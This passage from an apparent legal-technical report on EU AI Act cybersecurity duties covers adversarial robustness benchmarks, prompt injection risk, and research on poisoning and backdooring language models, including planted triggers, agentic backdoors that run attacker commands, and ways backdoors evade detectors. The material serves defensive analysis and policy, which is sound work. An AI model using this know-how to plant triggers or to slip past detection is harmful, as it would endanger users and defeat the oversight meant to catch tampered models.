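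The study also lists warning signs that a tester can check for. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it altogether, so an attack that still fails on some images under those conditions must be faulty. Allowing larger changes should also raise the attack's success rate. If it doesn't, the test is probably measuring the weakness of the attack.

By 2020, most researchers had learned to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested 13 defences from leading conferences, chosen to represent different ideas, and got past all of them with existing techniques. In most cases they reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model. The original teams had often reused an attack that had worked against an earlier defence without adapting it properly to their own. No single strategy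 would have defeated every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

The three studies examined 32 defences and got past 30, one of them only partly. The defences were not randomly sampled, so this proportion does not estimate how often defences fail in general. Tramèr and colleagues also do not claim that the ideas behind the 13 defences they examined were worthless. But reviewers had accepted all 13 papers, and the researchers who made the errors were specialists trying to test their defences honestly. A company's engineers, who may never have attacked a model before, are unlikely to do better.

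*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the Act's requirements down into concrete checks. The only method it lists for robustness to attacks is red teaming, in which the assessor examines whether somebody has tested the system by attacking it. Nearly all of the 13 defences would have passed that check.

### The current leaderboard

RobustBench runs the same test on every model to make results comparable. Its standard attack, AutoAttack, combines four methods and needs no tuning. The organisers also accept results from adaptive attacks and publish the lowest robust accuracy found. They describe the two approaches as complementary and say that adaptive evaluations "cannot be standardized by definition", because each must fit a particular defence.

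The table gives selected results as of April 2026. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), an analysis of the leaderboard's models. They are for a budget of 4/255 instead of 8/255 and cover only AutoAttack.

| Task and model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended model | 94.78% | 0.0% |
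| CIFAR-10, top-ranked model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS (two combined models) | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100, top-ranked model | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet, most robust model | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Defences have improved. RobustBench now lists the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04%, close to the 46% they first reported, so the best figure has risen by almost 30 points. Part of the gain came from scale, since the top-ranked model used an extra 300 million synthetic images in training. That is a lot of effort for a task with ten categories, and few makers of CV-sorting or medical software could match it.

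Some entries also show that better-adapted attacks can lower the upper bound on robustness. One model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but only 73.10% under a better-adapted attack. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, and a third from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack is still the usual test, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls it the evaluation that researchers widely regard as most reliable. That is probably fair among standard tests, but AutoAttack can still overstate robustness by several points.

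Even a correct average is a limited measure of security. A robust accuracy of 73.71% means that the model misclassified about a quarter of the images, either before or after the attack changed them. A real attacker can try several images and use whichever one works. If the results were independent, five photographs would all withstand the attack only 22% of the time. On the other hand, most outsiders don't know a model's parameters, which makes their task harder than the one on the leaderboard. The score can therefore overstate or understate the security of a particular product, and a provider needs to know who its attackers are before it can tell which.

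### Prompt injection

Defences are harder to measure for language models because there is no obvious limit on how an attacker can change the input. An adversarial image has to look like the original, but a CV, web page or e-mail can contain any text. There is no agreed distance from the original input within which a defence could be certified as safe, and testers cannot try every possible sentence.

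The weakness comes from how these models process text. A developer writes instructions such as "rank these applicants by experience", the software joins them to the applicants' CVs, and the model predicts what text should come next from the whole combined sequence. Training can make the model more likely to follow the developer's instructions, but this is a learned tendency, and nothing in the mechanism prevents a sentence in a CV from influencing the result as an instruction would.

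In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current language models do not enforce a security boundary inside a prompt. The comparison with SQL injection, which NIST's taxonomy also draws, can therefore mislead. A database can accept a command and a customer's name through separate channels, and a programmer who uses them properly removes the flaw, but a language model has no equivalent channels.

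The NCSC concluded that defenders may never be able to mitigate prompt injection fully and should focus on reducing its impact, according to Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025). TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that the agency advised developers to think of a language model as a "confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority. The NCSC's view is a judgement about how current models work and does not prove that no future design could separate instructions from data.

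Tests of defences for language models have had the same problem as tests of defences for image classifiers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attacks could get past most of the recent defences they examined.

Developers have since reported high scores. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct prompt injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The second figure matters more for a system that reads documents from strangers, and it means that about one attack in 35 succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who made 24 attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because a sentence that fails once may always fail, and one that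 works can be copied into thousands of CVs.

These percentages are also upper bounds, and they depend on the attacks in OpenAI's test. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark suggests how much the choice of test matters. It gives models long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks whether an attacker can steal data or manipulate the system. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which had resisted every attack in the other benchmarks the company knew of. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but a single verified success is enough to show that a perfect score on earlier tests did not mean immunity.

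It is less clear whether criminals exploit the weakness on a large scale. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, still ranks prompt injection as the most serious risk for applications built on language models. Known cases include EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that, according to Cross, could leak data without any action by the user. A small number of incidents may mean that defences around the models work, but it may also mean that attackers have easier options or that victims don't notice, so a provider can't infer that its own system is safe.

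### The price in accuracy

Article 15 requires both accuracy and cybersecurity, but a defence that improves one may harm the other. Researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable.

Bunzel traces the case for an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness to a 2019 theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues. For example, suppose a classifier can use one strong clue that points to the right answer 90% of the time, or thousands of faint clues that together are right 99% of the time. If an attacker can reverse all the faint clues with an invisible change, a robust classifier has to ignore them and accept 90% accuracy. Better training cannot help, because the extra accuracy came from the clues that the attacker controls.

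Other researchers reply that the conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on how one defines robustness or trains the model. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a proper definition could reconcile the two. The argument has some force, since people are good at recognising both ordinary and slightly altered pictures. This at least suggests that the faint clues are not essential for recognising everyday objects.

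Measurements show how much ordinary accuracy is lost with today's methods, but they can't settle whether the conflict is inherent. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with undefended ones. Against the best undefended model for each task, the average loss ranged from 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points. This comparison is harsh because the best undefended models often have a different design. Against undefended models of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 3.5 to 17.5 points. On ImageNet, where Bunzel could match every design exactly, it was 8.5 points.

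These matched figures also have weaknesses. About half of the matches across all tasks are approximate. Some robust models had millions of extra training images that their undefended counterparts lacked, which would make the defences' effect on performance look smaller than it is. The results vary widely, and one ImageNet model slightly outperformed its undefended match.

The MixedNUTS results suggest that part of the loss in accuracy on ordinary images comes from the method used to make a model robust. MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, it classifies almost 8 points more of the ordinary images correctly than the top-ranked model and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the trade-off is worse, as it gains only 1.5 points but loses 4. So a provider shouldn't assume that the first robust model it trains has the best available balance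 between ordinary and robust accuracy. Still, none of these results comes near the 99.5% that the best undefended model achieves on CIFAR-10.

Whether the price is worth paying depends partly on how often attacks occur. Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker has manipulated. The average robust model on ImageNet loses 8.5 points on ordinary images and gets 46.7% of attacked images right. If an undefended model fails on every attacked image, as the one on CIFAR-10 does, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only when

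46.7 × q > 8.5 × (1 − q)

which requires q to exceed about 15%. With the figures for the top CIFAR-10 model and its undefended counterpart, the threshold is only 1.5%.

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but they seldom are. For software that reads X-rays, manipulated images are presumably rare, and a loss of 8.5 points of accuracy would mean 85 more wrong readings per 1,000 patients. A provider that adopted adversarial training to satisfy the cybersecurity requirement could easily make the product more dangerous. For a system that checks faces at a border, attackers are a greater concern, and one impostor who gets through may do more harm than many travellers sent to a human officer by mistake.

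Article 15 does not rank accuracy and cybersecurity or specify how much of one a provider may give up for the other. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that the article leaves open what role accuracy should play in measuring robustness and cybersecurity. A provider can at least report ordinary accuracy beside robust accuracy, name the attack and its budget, and include the undefended model for comparison. Bunzel found that research papers almost never include this comparison, so the provider will usually have to train and test the undefended model itself.

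## Why poisoned or leaking models are hard to detect

Accuracy figures describe a model's behaviour only on the inputs that testers tried. If somebody has tampered with the training, the model may still handle all of those inputs correctly. It may contain a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until the input contains a particular trigger. For example, identity-checking software with a backdoor might accept any document bearing a particular mark.

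An ordinary error shows up in testing about as often as it will in use. If the software misreads one genuine document in 100, a test on 10,000 documents will turn up about 100 mistakes. But an attacker picks a trigger that honest users almost never produce. If one document in a million contains the trigger by chance, the same test has only a 1% chance of including one, and even then the single wrong answer would look like an ordinary mistake. Tests for evasion can also miss the trigger, since they search only for changes within a fixed limit and the trigger may lie outside it.

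### How much poison is enough

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, so anybody who can publish there may be able to influence the models. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained larger models on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever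 its input contained a certain phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A share of 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

Many providers of high-risk systems will never train a language model from scratch. They are more likely to fine-tune one, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of their own examples. Souly and colleagues also poisoned this stage, using Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and for Llama this held even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The poisoned models did about as well as clean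 ones on standard benchmarks.

The figure of 250 documents applies only to a simple behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged in its summary of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted during the original training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a product. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

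Anthropic also argued that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. That is true for a developer who can inspect the training data, but a company that builds CV-sorting software on somebody else's model usually cannot.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training stages. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that would run the attacker's program on the user's machine.

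The backdoor survived. When the trigger was a kind of file path that users might type anyway, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. This measure makes sense for an attacker who can wait, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is, since a success rate of 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7%.

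The poisoned models gave almost no sign of the backdoor in ordinary use. Without the trigger, they issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. After the initial training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

However, this attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish one. A share of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string as the trigger, the agent issued the command at least once for only 1.4% of prompts, and that result comes from a single training run. A harmful action therefore seems much harder to plant than gibberish, at least in models of this size.

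Poisoned text also has to reach the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would do so. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of web pages into plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Multiplied together, these figures give

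0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a training set. This is a lot of work for one person but feasible with automated accounts. The rate is an estimate based on one set of filters, and a developer with stricter ones could lower it considerably.

The two studies found opposite trends in how model size affects safety. Hu and colleagues found that the file-path attack's effectiveness rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, and their larger models kept less of it after fine-tuning. The smallest retained about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters retained under 15%. The planted behaviours differed, and both teams used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones,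 so neither trend can safely be applied to commercial models.

### Searching for the trigger

A provider that can't inspect the training data may still be able to inspect the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The scanner has the model generate text without a prompt, because the model may have memorised some of the poisoned training data and may repeat it.

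*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of that idea on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Of 512 generated texts, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The result shows that unprompted text from a backdoored model can look almost entirely innocent. However, the test covered a single backdoor and very short texts, so it doesn't show how often the scanner fails.

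Another approach is to look for traces of a backdoor in the parameters without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fixed a statistical rule before testing it on two small language models. The rule identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When Khilar trained models to defeat the rule, traces of the trigger remained in the parameters, but the rule no longer identified it. Detectors of adversarial examples failed similarly once attackers designed inputs to evade them.

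### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better detectors may catch more backdoors, but some will escape every practical detector if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* and give the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train its loan classifier. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

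Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. No tester has the unlimited computing time that might reveal such a backdoor.

The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check. The tampered model treats some digits of the application as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the untampered model. A tester who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to find even one case where the two models differ. This construction works for any model,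 but someone who can read the model's code might notice the signature check.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a second construction withstands full inspection, but only for particular training methods. One of these, random Fourier features, draws random numbers and then fits a simple model on top of them. The dishonest firm follows the method exactly and uses the correct data, but chooses numbers that only look random. Even a tester who sees the parameters, the training data and these numbers cannot efficiently tell that anything is wrong. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve, which is true if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Nobody has proved that they are, but cryptographers also base encryption schemes on their difficulty.

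The result also limits what a provider can prove about resistance to evasion. If a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, and an undetectable backdoor existed for that method, an attacker could produce a classifier that looks identical to a robust one but can be fooled on every input. No efficient check could then certify the robust classifier, because any efficient check that passed it would also pass the backdoored one.

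The theorem therefore rules out a general inspection that could declare any delivered model free of backdoors. It does not show that real attackers use undetectable backdoors, or that such backdoors exist for the large networks in commercial products. The signature construction does apply to those networks, but its backdoors are undetectable only to testers who cannot look inside the model.

The theorem also concerns an attacker who controls the training, which is closer to what the AI Act calls model poisoning than to data poisoning. For attackers who can only supply poisoned data, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a result that favours defenders. Suppose the information about the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The model must then have learned to recognise the trigger from those examples, and a defender with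 equally many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn from that many labelled examples.

A provider that suspects nothing has no examples of triggered inputs, and Kaneko's proof doesn't show how to find any or how to detect that a backdoor exists. The proof is most useful after an incident, when investigators have logs of the inputs that caused the damage.

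### Defences that don't depend on detection

A provider can check where a model came from instead of what it contains, and the draft cybersecurity standard sets separate duties for the supply chain. The strongest check of this kind is a mathematical proof from the contractor that it ran the agreed training program correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and that producing it takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The proof works only if the bank can specify the training program, which a bank that hires a contractor for its expertise usually can't do.

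A short round of retraining may not remove a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature backdoors can persist through further training. Retraining from scratch would remove a backdoor planted by the contractor, but it would cost as much as training a new model and would leave any poisoned data in place.

Adding random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, can disrupt a trigger, but the defender has to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it.

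Finally, a provider can limit the damage a triggered model could do. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and asking a person to confirm dangerous ones. This suits their backdoor well, because the harmful command is visible whatever the trigger. It suits the loan classifier less well, since an approval bought from a dishonest contractor looks like any other. The bank could still have a loan officer review large loans, which would cap the loss from each one.

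### Models that reveal their training data

A leaking model is hard to recognise because its answers may be correct. Membership inference works because models tend to fit their training examples more closely than other data, so unusually high confidence about a patient's record suggests that the model was trained on it.

Testers measure the success of such an attack by two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of people in the training data whom the attacker correctly identifies. The false-positive rate is the share of other people whom the attacker wrongly identifies as being in the data. As with robust accuracy, testing alone can't establish that a model is safe, because a better attack may reveal more.

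Differential privacy provides a mathematical limit instead. Let A(D) be the model that a training program A produces from data D. The program is differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

where P is a probability, exp(ε) is 2.718 raised to the power ε, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. A small ε means that the result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. Developers usually achieve this by capping each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise, which tends to make the model less accurate.

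The definition limits every possible membership attack. Let t be the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, and ignore δ. Applying the inequality to the cases in which the attacker answers "yes, in the data" gives

t ≤ exp(ε) × f

Applying it to the "no" answers, with the two data sets swapped, gives 1 − f ≤ exp(ε) × (1 − t), which rearranges to

t ≤ 1 − exp(−ε) × (1 − f)

Both limits hold, so the lower one counts. For an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, they work out as follows.

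| Privacy parameter ε | Limit from "yes" answers | Limit from "no" answers | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 63.6% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 86.6% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 95.1% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.2% | 54.6% |
| 5 | 148.4% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Suppose the attacker has a list of 1,000 people, 100 of whom were in the hospital's training data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacker wrongly identifies nine people on average as being in the data. With ε = 1, the attacker correctly identifies at most 2.7 patients on average, so fewer than a quarter of the identifications are right. With ε = 5, the guarantee allows up to 99.3 correct identifications on average, so about 92% could be right.

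These figures are ceilings, not forecasts. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that the guarantee holds even against an attacker who already knows every record except one. Few real attackers know that much, so a model with a large ε may resist them quite well. Developers often accept values of ε up to 10, where the ceiling is above 99.99%. Such a model may be safe in practice, but the evidence for that comes from testing, not from the guarantee.

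A differential privacy parameter needs explaining before anyone can use it to compare two products. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) covers five versions of differential privacy relevant to the 2020 US census, each with its own parameters. A provider that reports "ε = 3" without naming the version and the value of δ has not fully stated the guarantee.

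NIST addressed this problem in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Special Publication 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST describes differential privacy as relatively mature but says that a lack of standards can make it hard to use well. For example, a vendor may promise that nobody can be re-identified from a database, and the buyer needs a way to judge that claim. Near and colleagues arrange the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describe common mistakes developers make when putting the mathematics into practice.

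A provider can use the guidelines to examine a differential privacy guarantee, but it still has to justify its choice of ε, since Article 15 sets no value. The right value plausibly depends on the data, because knowing that someone is in a hospital's training set may reveal an illness, while knowing that they are in a set of traffic photographs may reveal very little. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent model extraction, since it limits only what a model reveals about any one person.

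### Missing base rates

A bank assessing the risk of a backdoor can estimate how much a fraudulent loan would cost. It can't easily estimate the probability of a backdoor, because public records contain little information about how often attackers plant them in comparable systems.

The EU cybersecurity agency's *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest European surveys of attacks. It analyses 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. Attempts to overwhelm websites or services with traffic made up 76.7% of them, and intrusions 17.8%. The survey's overview gives no figure for attacks on AI models, and its summary mentions model poisoning as a technique attackers use but gives no count.

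The lack of a figure doesn't mean that such attacks are rare. Boutemeur and colleagues warn that public sources and voluntary reports give an incomplete picture, and that spying campaigns typically come to light six months to more than four years after the event. A backdoor could stay hidden even longer, because the model keeps working and the victim has no reason to investigate. The CVE list, a widely used public catalogue, gives each known flaw in ordinary software an identifier. Poisoned and leaking models have no established equivalent, so a provider may not hear that someone else has found a backdoor in the same component.

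More inspections would help only if inspectors knew what share of backdoors their method missed. Suppose they examined 300 randomly chosen systems and found no backdoors. If their method caught every backdoor, they could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of such systems have one. If it caught only one in ten, the limit would rise to about 10%. Nobody knows the catch rate for backdoors built to escape detection, so even a long series of clean inspections would not give the bank a probability for its risk assessment.

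## What "state of the art" means in law

A provider that cannot estimate how likely a backdoor is must still decide when it has done enough. The AI Act's main guidance on this is in Article 8(1). Under the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements while "taking into account" their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 15 doesn't mention the state of the art, but the phrase in Article 8(1) applies to every requirement in that part of the Act, including cybersecurity.

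The Act doesn't define "state of the art", and the Commission means something much less demanding by it than machine-learning researchers do. Researchers use it for the best result anyone has achieved, such as the top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard.

### The Commission's definition

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) comes closest to an official definition. It replaced a 2023 request and sets out what CEN and CENELEC's standards must contain. It describes the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" and "accepted as good practice in technology". The term does "not necessarily" include the latest research if that is still experimental or immature. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had interpreted the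 phrase similarly in a footnote to its 2023 report.

Leaving out the newest research makes good technical sense. If the law had required providers to install the latest published defences in 2020, some would have chosen from the 13 that Tramèr and colleagues defeated that year. They might have reduced their systems' accuracy for very little protection.

But the definition gives a provider only weak legal support. It is addressed to the bodies that write the standards, so a court interpreting Article 8(1) could depart from it. The decision containing it is due to expire on 28 February 2027, about nine months before the high-risk requirements start to apply. The words "not necessarily" also allow the argument that a particular research result is mature enough to count.

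The Commission has not been consistent either. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 8*, a page of its online guide to the Act, paraphrases the state of the art as "the latest developments in AI technology", which is nearly the opposite of the definition the Commission gave CEN and CENELEC. A small company is more likely to read this non-binding summary than the annex to a standardisation request. Clearer guidance may come later, since the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements themselves to further guidelines.

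### Three levels in a German nuclear case

German judges faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when the owner of a farm within a mile of a planned nuclear reactor at Kalkar sued to have the reactor's licence revoked. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A lower court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for reactors of this type. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) and distinguished three ways a statute can refer to technology.

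If a statute refers to generally recognised technical rules, authorities and courts only have to find out what most practising engineers think, but the law lags behind new technology. If it refers to the state of the art, a technique can count before it is generally recognised or confirmed in practice. This keeps the law more up to date but makes it harder for authorities to establish the facts. A reference to existing scientific knowledge, as in the Atomic Energy Act, is stricter still. The court held that it obliges the authority to follow the principle of the best possible protection against dangers and risks.

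The AI Act's phrase combines the first two of these formulas. "Generally acknowledged" resembles the recognised rules, whereas the German "state of the art" does not require general recognition. The Commission's definition, which refers to accepted good practice, is also closer to the recognised rules. A German lawyer who reads "state of the art" in the AI Act may therefore expect a stricter duty than the Commission intended.

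A German court's categories are not binding in EU law. But Schmitz argued in a paper that the German scheme can also work at EU level. The paper examined how EU data-protection and telecommunications law use "state of the art" and found no standard legal definition. For the AI Act, the German scheme is useful mainly because it shows that legislators could have chosen stricter formulas.

The Constitutional Court also accepted some legal uncertainty from vague terms, reasoning that rigid safety rules would hold back technical development and make people less safe. The same argument can be made for Article 15, since a list of approved defences from 2018 would be nearly useless today. However, vague wording leaves the hard decisions to whoever applies the law. At Kalkar, a licensing authority made those decisions and examined the reactor before anyone could build it. A provider of CV-sorting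 software assesses its own product, so a company that benefits from a lenient answer is the first to decide what the vague words require.

### Data protection and product liability

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, also refers to the state of the art. According to *Task Force "State of the art (in IT security)"*, a web page by the German IT security association TeleTrusT, legislators have not defined the term technically. TeleTrusT set up a working group in 2015 to help companies work out its meaning for themselves. Article 32 also lets an organisation weigh the cost of a measure, which Articles 8 and 15 of the AI Act don't mention. Because Article 32 protects only personal data, it matters when a hospital model leaks patient records but has little bearing on an attack that uses a sticker to fool a camera.

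Product liability law uses a much stricter test, although for a different purpose. Under the EU's 1985 directive, a producer must pay for damage caused by a defect in its product even if it was not at fault. It can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it put the product into circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

The leading case on this defence is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). British law referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered", and the Commission complained that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence. The court dismissed the complaint, largely because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the law that way. But it also explained that the relevant knowledge under the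 directive includes "the most advanced level of such knowledge", regardless of the industry's usual practices and safety standards or what the particular producer knew.

The court's one limit was that the knowledge must have been accessible at the time. It left the details to national courts. Accessible knowledge presumably includes a paper that anyone can download, but not a finding that a rival company has kept secret.

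Directive 2024/2853 replaces these rules for products marketed after 9 December 2026, and it covers software. The new liability rules will therefore apply to AI products about a year before Article 15 applies to the sensitive uses in Annex III, and well over a year before Article 15 applies to products such as medical devices. Courts will probably apply the 1997 judgment as far as the new wording allows.

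### One attack under each test

Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-ray images. Two years before the sale, a university team published an attack that makes such software miss a fracture by adding a faint pattern to the image. Another team has since published a defence. It did well in that team's own tests, but no hospital has used it and no independent researcher has tried to defeat it.

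The AI Act requires the company to take the attack into account. Article 9 requires it to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and the attack is a known risk because it was described two years ago in a publication about the same kind of software. The company has to take accepted measures, such as controlling who can alter stored images. Under Article 13, it must also tell hospitals what level of cybersecurity they can expect and which known circumstances may affect it, which would plausibly include the attack. But it probably doesn't have to install the new defence, because one team's results are not accepted good practice.

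| Test | What it refers to | Must the company adopt the new defence? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, with the Commission's definition | Accepted good practice | Probably not, but it must assess the attack |
| German "generally recognised technical rules" | The majority view among practising engineers | No |
| German "state of the art" | Advanced techniques, even without general recognition | Possibly, if the authority finds the evidence convincing |
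| German "existing scientific knowledge" | Every precaution that current science shows to be necessary | Yes, if the precaution is necessary |
| GDPR, Article 32 | An undefined state of the art, weighed against cost and risk | Probably not, but it should be able to explain why |
| Product liability | The most advanced accessible knowledge about the defect | No, but it may have to pay for the damage |

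The test in German nuclear law would be the hardest to meet before the sale. An operator must take every necessary precaution, so if no proven technique exists, that is a reason to refuse the licence. Applied to the X-ray software, this test could keep the product off the market until someone showed that the new defence, or another one, worked.

Product liability doesn't require the company to adopt any defence in advance, but it can still be expensive. Suppose somebody manipulates a patient's X-ray, the software misses her fracture, and she never regains full use of her wrist. The company can't rely on the exemption for defects that nobody could have discovered, because a paper had described the weakness two years earlier. The exemption doesn't cover a discoverable defect, even if nobody knew how to repair it.

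The patient still has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The company might win by arguing that software isn't defective if nobody knows how to make it safer, or that the attacker caused the harm. But compliance with the AI Act would not settle the case, even if the company had followed every accepted practice and passed its conformity assessment. The warning it gave hospitals under Article 13 might help the patient's lawyer, because it would show that the company knew about the attack.

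This is less contradictory than it seems, because the AI Act determines whether the company may sell the software, while liability law determines who bears the loss if it injures somebody. A provider that relies on accepted practice alone may satisfy the AI Act, but it has not addressed its liability.

### A limit on the duty or a required result

The harder case is when the company has taken every accepted measure and the attack still often works. Under a "ceiling" reading of the Act, an authority can demand no more than accepted practice, so the company may sell the system. Under a "result" reading, the system has to be safe enough, so the company may not sell it if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

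The ceiling reading rests on the following argument:

1. Article 8(1) requires compliance "taking into account" the generally acknowledged state of the art.
2. The state of the art means accepted good practice.
3. For some attacks, engineers have no accepted defence.
4. The law should not require a provider to do what nobody knows how to do.
5. An authority therefore cannot demand anything more against those attacks.

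Several provisions support it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and measures "where appropriate". Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Article 9(3) is the most helpful because it limits the risk management duties to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. If nobody can reasonably mitigate an attack, the risk seems to fall outside Article 9.

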